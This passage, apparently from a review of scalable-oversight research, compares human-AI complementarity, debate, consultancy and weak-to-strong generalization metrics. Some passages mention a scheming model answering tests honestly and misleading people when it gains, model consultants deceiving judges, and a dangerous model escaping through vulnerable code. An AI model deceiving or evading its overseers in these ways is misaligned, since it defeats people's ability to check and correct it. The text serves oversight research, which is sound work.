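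This is encouraging for work such as reading medical scans, where the correct answer eventually becomes known. Overseers of a model more capable than human experts would get feedback only on easier questions, and they might learn to trust it from cases that don't resemble the ones that matter.

### Aiming to beat both

Google DeepMind's goal of beating both people alone and AI alone is called complementarity. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that it should be possible in principle because people and models have different strengths, and they propose two ways to achieve it. Rater assistance gives people an AI helper, while hybridisation collects separate judgments from people and AI and chooses between them case by case.

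Their main evidence is the fact-checking study, in which the combination beat the AI fact-checker by 3.6 points. The gain depended on knowing when to ignore the AI. Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. On the full set, the same vote was 7 points less accurate than the fact-checker. So overseers who are less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the results if someone can identify the cases where they are more accurate.

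The kind of help mattered too. On those 280 sentences, people who saw search results and quotations but no verdict did 8 points better than unassisted people where the fact-checker was right, and no worse where it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted people where it was wrong.

A broader test in 2026 was much less successful. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the people were more than 420 members of the public. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9% and the best combination of the two 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain is about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to rule out luck.

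People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe could have scored nearly 78%. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide. On the deception questions, it was no better than a coin toss at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. (The AI was judging another model's behaviour in some of these, so relying on it would mean automated oversight rather than trust in the overseen model.)

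Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. This was just above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so most of the gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers.

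In another method, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This method helped with long documents but scored zero on all three sets of deception questions. The AI would divide a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the model in the conversation was being deceptive.

### Passing with fewer catches

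The largest test so far shows that a method can meet the standard while making overseers worse at finding the model's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and plans that an AI agent should not carry out. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The results below are for groups of three people, using each group's most common answer. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones.

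| | Trusting Gemini | People alone | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 63.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got right | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 0% | 36% | 22% |

With help, people went from just below the deference baseline to just above it, and their uplift was positive. But when Gemini was wrong, they were right about two-fifths less often. There was a similar fall, from 36.7% to 20.6%, when Anthropic's Sonnet offered people three possible answers. When detailed plans were unsafe, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time alone, and 84.9% or 81.2% of the time with the two kinds of help.

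Shi and colleagues say their comparisons do not establish that the help caused these changes. Gemini could search the web for some of the answers in the first column but not when it was helping people, so its answers in the two settings sometimes differed. The one-point margin over the baseline could also be luck. Still, an overseer whose mistakes increasingly match the model's is a poor safeguard, even if the average score goes up.

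Unassisted people failed the standard but were arguably more useful. They were 2.8 points less accurate than Sonnet, yet they were right on more than a third of the items it got wrong. Choosing perfectly between their answers and Sonnet's would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but nobody has found a way to choose that well. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, and on average the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources.

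### Losing to deference can be worthwhile

Deferring to the model never catches an error, so the accuracy of deference can be a misleading target when errors are harmful. Suppose a model produces 1,000 pieces of code, of which 900 are safe. Accepting everything gives 90% accuracy and lets through 100 unsafe pieces. An overseer who rejects 60 of the unsafe pieces and 90 of the safe ones has 87% accuracy, which is worse than deference, but lets through only 40 unsafe pieces. The overseer is worth having if accepting an unsafe piece does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The ratio would usually be far higher for code that handles payments or controls machinery.

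The standard also becomes harder to meet as the model improves, even if the overseer stays equally good. When the model is right 99% of the time, an overseer who catches half of its errors gains half a percentage point of accuracy. Wrongly rejecting one good answer in 190 would cancel that gain, and few people are that careful. The 1% of answers that are wrong could still include the most dangerous errors.

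Some overseers do worse than deference because they are too suspicious, not because they are catching important errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4,551 judgments by AI overseers, found that detailed accounts of how a piece of work had been done led some overseers to reject correct work with confidence, but did not make them miss errors. This is another reason to count wrong rejections separately from missed errors. Doing worse than deference is not justified when an overseer catches almost no errors.

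The deference baseline also assumes that a model's accuracy in the experiment predicts its accuracy in use fairly well. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary mistakes. But a scheming model might answer test questions honestly and mislead people only when it had something to gain, so 95% accuracy on the test would be a weak reason to trust it. Jain and colleagues give this as one reason to keep people involved even if AI becomes better at rating answers.

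Complete deference makes an overseer useless for training. Roger points out that if the non-expert learned to trust the model fully, every answer would earn the maximum reward and training could no longer improve the model. He recommends that non-experts score each argument as if the model had been assigned its side at random instead of choosing it. An overseer who sometimes rejects answers for good reasons can still teach the model something, even if they are less accurate than one who always defers.

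## How far do debate results depend on the chosen comparison?

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model trained to win debates would do best by telling the truth. Researchers have tested debate more than any other oversight method, and whether it seems to work depends largely on what they compare it with. There are five main comparisons:

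- a judge working alone, who sees only the question and the possible answers
- random consultancy, where researchers assign one model an answer to argue for, and the answer is wrong half the time
- double consultancy, where two models argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments
- open consultancy, where one model argues for the answer it thinks is right
- a judge who can read everything the debaters can read

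Debate usually beats random consultancy, but in the main test it beat double consultancy only narrowly. Whether it beats a judge working alone depends on the task. Its results against open consultancy are mixed, and in the main studies it does worse than a judge with full information.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Two experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result with longer, more interactive debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters were people, standing in for skilled future AI debaters, and 12 of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set used in the first sandwiching experiment, but each had only two possible answers. The debaters could read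 the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of random consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. This time debate beat random consultancy by 22 points with a language model as judge and by 10 with human judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

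All three studies used QuALITY questions with two answers.

| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Random consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (2023) | about 50% | 74% | – | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4, judged by people (2023) | about 50% | 80% | – | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (2024) | 60% | 78% | – | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
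| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by a model (2024) | 48% | 54% | – | 76% | 92.5% |
| Trained Llama, judged by a model (2024) | – | 68% | 75% | 77% | – |

(Michael and colleagues did not test judges alone. The table gives about 50% because nearly all of their judges began with no real preference between the answers.)

Only Khan and colleagues report a PGR, about 0.6 for model judges. The same formula gives 0.80 for the human debates of 2023 and 0.56 for the consultancies. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, it gives 0.97 if the ceiling is 89% and 0.70 if the ceiling is 100%. The 89% is a published score on a wider set of questions, from which the researchers kept only those that every reader with enough time had got right, so the true ceiling may be 100%.

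### Information the judge lacks

The stories are fiction, so a judge who has not read them mostly has to guess. Almost any method that shows the judge relevant passages will beat guessing, even if the arguments are poor. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. The quotations strongly favoured the true answer, and arguing freely gave the debater defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. Much of debate's uplift on these questions may therefore come from letting the judge see parts of the story.

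Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine tasks, with four language models as judges. On three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. All the judges except the weakest did better on these tasks after a debate than alone, but every judge did better when it could read the article than in either of those conditions.

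Five other tasks covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, with no article to hide. Here the benefit of debate mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The results for the two judges in the middle are the most informative, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. Their results suggest a small benefit from debate at best. On the remaining task, which used images, debate made no significant difference.

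The researchers also read 12 debates about logic problems in which their best judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. Kenton and colleagues think fine-tuning the judge might help, since models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

These tasks are probably a better guide to future oversight than the stories, because a company can usually give its reviewers the same files it gives the model.

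Even on the stories, accuracy can make debate look more helpful than it was. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer:

**Score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds**

A judge who rated both answers equally likely and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, which is slightly better. Judges of GPT-4's debates averaged −1.20, even though they were right 78% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of that loss. Most of it came from the probabilities the judges gave, because the formula heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

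### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues introduced random consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned to argue for either. Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate.

The trouble is that the result depends heavily on how readily the judge agrees. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the true answers a consultant argues for and a fraction *b* of the false ones:

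**Accuracy in random consultancy = (a + 1 − b) / 2**

A judge who accepts every consultant's answer scores 50%. Arnesen and colleagues report that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even if that judge accepted every true answer, it must also have accepted over 80% of the false ones, so it could not have scored more than 60%, and it actually scored 54%. A debate judge can't make this mistake because it can't agree with both sides. Much of debate's 22-point lead may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to agree with consultants rather than anything the debaters did.

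Arnesen and colleagues removed most of this handicap by fine-tuning their judge to treat the consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong. In their experiment, debate led random consultancy by only 9 points. The debaters and the judge also differed from those in the earlier study, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole change.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how well the consultant lies. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This helps explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4, since judges can find the truth more easily when the consultant is a bad liar.

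Supporters of debate can reply that the trend matters more than the size of the lead. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants to persuade had no clear effect. If this trend continues, debate will become more useful as models improve. The trend is the best evidence for debate in these studies, and it depends less on the baseline because it compares debate at different levels of skill. However, Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect, mostly on tasks where the judge could not see the article.

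Researchers still use consultancy as a baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, and reports that debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, human or model.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

Unlike random consultancy, a debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets the debaters attack each other's arguments. The judge could hear both cases without a debate, so only the attacks require one.

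Arnesen and colleagues compared three forms of consultancy on 433 questions. In the ordinary form, the judge heard one side and was right 68% of the time. Having the judge assess each side separately and combining the two assessments raised accuracy to 72%. In double consultancy, where the judge saw both cases together, accuracy was 75%. A full debate reached 77%.

So hearing both sides accounted for 7 of the 9 points between random consultancy and debate. Rebuttals could have added at most the remaining 2 points in this comparison, and two results suggest they added less. Single-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, were as accurate as two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant benefit from extra rounds.

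This casts some doubt on the original case for debate, which relies on debaters exposing their opponents' lies. Rebuttals may be unnecessary for the stories if one good quotation settles most questions. They might matter more in longer chains of reasoning, although the logic debates suggest that the judge could miss them there too.

Debate may still be the better way to *train* a model. After training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted 96% more words, while their consultants quoted 70% fewer and repeated themselves more. The trained consultants' win rates also transferred less well to a different judge, perhaps because they had learned one judge's weaknesses. All three forms of consultancy used these same consultants, so some of debate's 2-point lead over double consultancy may come from what the debaters learned in training rather than from their replies to each other.

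### When the model chooses its answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This is consultancy, except that the model chooses which answer to defend and is usually right. In laboratory experiments, the model is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

The change can transform a judge's score without any change in the judge. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer:

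**Accuracy in open consultancy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)**

A gullible judge might accept 95% of true answers and 85% of false ones. In random consultancy, this judge is right 55% of the time. If the consultant is right on 88% of questions, the same judge is right 85% of the time. A debate with 76% accuracy would beat the first score by 21 points and fall short of the second by 9.

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison by sorting their existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the model argued for its preferred answer, the one it would have given anyway. This answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on the image task. They sorted the debates the same way, treating the debater who argued for the model's preferred answer as the one under examination.

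Compared with open consultancy, debate failed to improve judges' accuracy. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were less accurate in debate. On the other tasks, the best judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did worse in debate.

But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to reject it after a debate. They also rejected more right answers. This may still be better overall, especially in training, where a judge who accepts a model's mistakes rewards the model for making them.

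More recent models have done better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes a solution to a coding, logic or maths problem, and a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model from the same company then judges the solution. Debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy compared with open consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and did not reject noticeably more right ones. The other three combinations, all with weaker models, showed no clear difference.

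This is the most encouraging result so far against a demanding baseline. The judges were models, so it isn't the test with human judges that Recchia and colleagues found missing. There are also two reasons to interpret it cautiously.

The judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts. If so, much of the gain came from trusting a second strong model instead of the first, and debate should also have to beat the critic's own verdicts. A commenter objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't taking part in an adversarial debate, and that the set-up is closer to a grader with extra help.

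Some of the gain also depends on which form of open consultancy is the baseline. In the main version, the consultant gives a solution and then explains it over several turns. In a simpler version, the judge sees only the solution. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for the maths problems, which give equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters / judge | Debate | Solution with further explanation | Solution only |
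|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate beats the longer consultancy in every row, but the simpler one only in the top row. In the other two rows, the judge did as well as with debate, or better, when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and concluded that a consultant's further explanations often persuade judges to accept mistakes. Debate comfortably beat both versions on the logic problems and, with the larger Qwen models, on code.

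The choice of macro-F1 also matters. A judge who accepts every solution from a model that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378. The commenter worried that macro-F1 would therefore favour debate, because judges in consultancy agree more often. Elasky and colleagues responded with the accuracy figures above, which show gains in the same five combinations, so the choice of metric did not produce the result.

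### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater has to defend its side even when the opponent has proved it wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without this rule. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five rounds, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

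The researchers used 620 graduate-level and expert-level questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. They repeated the test with two pairs of models and two weak judges, and their averages show how much the comparison matters:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
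| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate scored 49.2%, almost 30 points more than the judge alone. But exactly one of the two models was right on each question, so choosing between their answers at random would score 50%. The judge's improvement therefore came from seeing two plausible answers, and the arguments about them apparently added nothing. Double consultancy did better than debate, so the exchange between the debaters may even have done harm.

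Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, the result Jiang and colleagues emphasise. It also beat double consultancy overall, though not with GPT-4o and Claude. On average it did slightly worse than trusting the stronger model, but an overseer might not know which model is stronger. The advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. When the researchers tried stronger judges with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did about 3 points better.

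The judge contributed very little to disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their agreed answer on 605 of them. This works well when both models are trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues assume they are. If the models agreed on a false answer, whether by mistake or on purpose, this judge would almost certainly accept it. A method can therefore beat debate on accuracy by leaving the overseer almost nothing to do.

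### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They illustrate the problem with a rule they call OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. This is the same as the deference baseline. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of school maths problems, it chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any method that relied on a weak judge's own decisions, even though it is "equivalent to having *no* scalable oversight at all".

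They also reject the two usual baselines. A judge working alone has less information than a judge of a debate, and nobody knows how to adjust for the difference. Random consultancy is wrong half the time by design, so beating it mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that it was probably a weak baseline. Open consultancy avoids that problem, but its results depend on how honest today's models are, and future models may differ.

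Their alternative is to measure how much a method rewards a model for telling the truth. They run the method twice on each question, once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for the false one, and record how far the judge believes the agent each time:

**Agent score difference = log(belief in the truthful agent) − log(belief in the lying agent)**

In their example, the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to the truthful agent's answer and 0.6 to the lying agent's. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0 and the model has no reason to be honest, even though the rule looked unbeatable on accuracy.

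This is an improvement for comparing training methods. A positive difference means that a model seeking the judge's approval would do better by telling the truth, however often it does so now. But the measure is little help in deciding whether to rely on the verdicts. The judge in the example thinks the lying agent is more likely right than wrong, and would accept its answer. The formula also depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a judge who gave 0.08 and 0.06 would get the same 0.29. Like uplift and PGR, the agent score difference is a relative standard, and it sets no limit on how many lies the judge accepts.

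Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the agents were Claude and DeepSeek models, some of which had a calculator. The researchers calculated the results using a version of the formula without logarithms, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and has a maximum of 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
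| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but only slightly ahead of a judge who ignored the agents. Consultancy did far worse than the judge alone, so it looks like an even weaker baseline than its critics thought. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking the consultant questions makes the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did not have this effect. They may be right, but they also gave the consultants different instructions from the other agents, which could explain part of the gap.

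The test is small, with one judge and one kind of problem, and its averages could hide rare but more important failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases in future, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let a dangerous model escape.

A more basic limit is that the lying agent is an ordinary model told to argue for a false answer, so the score depends on how well it does this. The 2023 consultancies give a rough idea of how much this matters, if we use the share of answers that judges accepted in place of probabilities. Judges accepted 74% of GPT-4's true answers and 13% of its false ones, for a score of about 1.7. With human consultants, they accepted 40% of the false answers and, judging from the overall accuracy, about 88% of the true ones, for a score of about 0.8. The same method scored less than half as high when the liars were better.

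## What does the recovered share of the performance gap measure?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) usually scores the model that learns from the judge's labels, while debate experiments usually score the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PGR in 2023, and many later studies have adopted it.

### Calculating PGR

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues split the training questions in half. The supervisor learns from the correct answers to the first half and then labels the second half with probabilities, so it might rate an answer as 70% likely to be correct. The strong model, called the student, learns only from those labels. Another copy of the strong model, called the ceiling model, learns from correct answers instead. All three models are then tested on the same new questions.

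Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed this procedure with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor and the much larger Qwen-14B as the student. The models had to judge whether proposed answers to science questions were correct. GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%:

**PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 ≈ 0.46**

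The student recovered a little under half of the gap. The formula leaves out how well the student did before training, so a positive PGR doesn't show that training improved the student. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training.

### Why a perfect copy scores 0

A student that gives the supervisor's answer to every test question has the supervisor's accuracy, so the top of the fraction is 0. But the training rewards copying, because the student's task is to predict the supervisor's labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that replicated the experiment in 2024, points out that the method therefore depends on the student not being too good at copying.

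Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the student can easily copy the supervisor. They added the supervisor's verdict to each question and asked for the student's answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit of this kind:

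**Student's improvement over the supervisor ≤ C × √(disagreement between them)**

Here C is a constant, and the theorem measures both error and disagreement by how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ordinary training reduces the disagreement, which also lowers the maximum the student can gain. But disagreement doesn't guarantee improvement, because the theorem also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by an equal amount.

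### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Before the experiment starts, the student has learned a great deal from predicting huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The labels only have to show it which of its existing abilities the task calls for.

Scattered errors mislead a student less than consistent ones because no rule predicts which labels are wrong. The correct rule therefore fits the labels best, and a student with enough examples can find it. But if the supervisor mislabels all the longest questions, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

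Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers on science questions. A student that could reproduce the supervisor's judgments exactly barely improved on them. It did much better than its labels when they were equally inaccurate but the errors were random. The errors of real small models seem to fall between these two cases. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree only as often as its supervisor was right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

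A supervisor may also know things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted test questions by which models had answered them correctly. Where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, students were right 71.9% of the time, presumably because training had brought out what they already knew. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor passing on knowledge, although some could be luck when the questions have only two possible answers.

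Students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

### Language, chess and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested them in three settings:

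- 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted to a choice between two answers
- chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move
- ChatGPT reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts.

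| | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | From near 0 with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

PGR also rose with supervisor size on the language tasks and chess. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2.

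The result for reward modelling is the most worrying for oversight. Developers use reward models to turn human preferences into a training signal, so this setting is the closest of the three to how they train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without better methods, ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

They tried to improve the results in each setting. For language, they added a confidence loss, which lets the student partly trust itself:

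**Training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict**

The student's prediction counts as 1 if it favours "correct" and 0 otherwise. The weight on that prediction, α, rises to 0.75 early in training for the largest students. If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student favours "correct", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, which trains the student to keep its own prediction.

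With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students. It also did little when copying the supervisor was easy. With the supervisor's verdict added to each question, the average PGR was only 0.046. The method also relied on knowing that about half of the answers were correct, because the researchers adjusted the student's verdicts to match that proportion. The adjustment made little difference on most tasks but a significant difference on a few. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the proportion from the supervisor's labels.

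For chess, the smallest model trained a slightly larger one, which trained an even larger one, and so on up to the final student. Training in these smaller steps improved PGR considerably, especially for the largest students. In early tests, the same approach helped only slightly with language and not at all with reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations without revealing which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so they may have contained information that a weak supervisor could not provide.

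No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues described them as proofs of concept that they would not recommend using in practice.

### What PGR is good for

PGR lets researchers compare experiments with different amounts of room for improvement. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the student's lead over its supervisor on the science questions fell from 13.2 points to 4.3. PGR hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45, because the new supervisor was already right 83.8% of the time and there was less to gain. PGR also helps researchers compare tasks, such as chess puzzles with many possible moves and questions with two possible answers.

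The ceiling also helps to distinguish bad supervision from a lack of ability, which uplift and absolute accuracy can't do on their own. After learning from GPT-2's labels, Qwen-14B answered only 65.9% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly. The same model reached 89.9% when it learned from correct answers, so the lower score was due to GPT-2's labels rather than a lack of ability. If the ceiling had been 67%, better supervision would have made almost no difference.

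These experiments need no human participants, so researchers can make the supervisor a thousand times smaller than the student, and Wen and colleagues could leave the search for better methods to AI agents.

Success with weak supervisors could also be useful straight away. If supervision by a model like GPT-3 were enough to align GPT-4, developers would need much less human labour.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

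Burns and colleagues had two main reservations about using small models in place of people, and both suggest that their results may be too optimistic.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing. The student models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting the judgments of the small models that supervised them. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a much bigger problem when the supervisors are human, and the experiment with the added verdicts shows how bad the results could be.

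The students' pretraining text may also have included examples of people doing similar tasks. Simple science questions, for example, are common online. A model more capable than any human would have abilities that nobody had demonstrated in its training data, and these might be harder to bring out.

The researchers tested the second concern with pictures. Their students used image models trained without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier.

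| | Smaller gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

So weak labels can bring out an ability that was never demonstrated to the model. However, people can recognise everyday objects well, so recognising them is still quite different from the superhuman work that people would need to oversee.

PGR also depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors, and PGR varied widely between them. The errors were random in one set, fell on the longest questions in another, and fell on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently right in another. Results based on a small model's errors may therefore be a poor guide to results with human errors, even if the people were exactly as accurate as the small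 model. As one check, the researchers suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results are similar.

They also did not use their reward models to train a chatbot. A chatbot trained to score highly may learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates, so they left open whether a student with a high PGR would still judge replies accurately during such training. Their wider plan for aligning superhuman models assumes that a model isn't already deceptive when alignment training begins.

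### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI's models and chat data were private, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly. EleutherAI used models that anyone can download, with the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising Llama 3 8B. It tested them on 25 datasets, nearly all from the original 22 language tasks or variants of them.

Instead of accuracy, EleutherAI used a score called ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. EleutherAI set these aside, since with almost no gap to recover, PGR would have been mostly noise. (Three of the four were about ethics and one was a science quiz. It is surprising that such a small model did so well on them, and the converted questions may have contained some kind of giveaway.)

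PGR was positive on all 21 other datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect is not specific to OpenAI's models.

The support for the confidence loss was much weaker. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, because Burns and colleagues also found little benefit with models of roughly this size. EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the student relabel its own training data and learn from the new labels, but none helped consistently. These results suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

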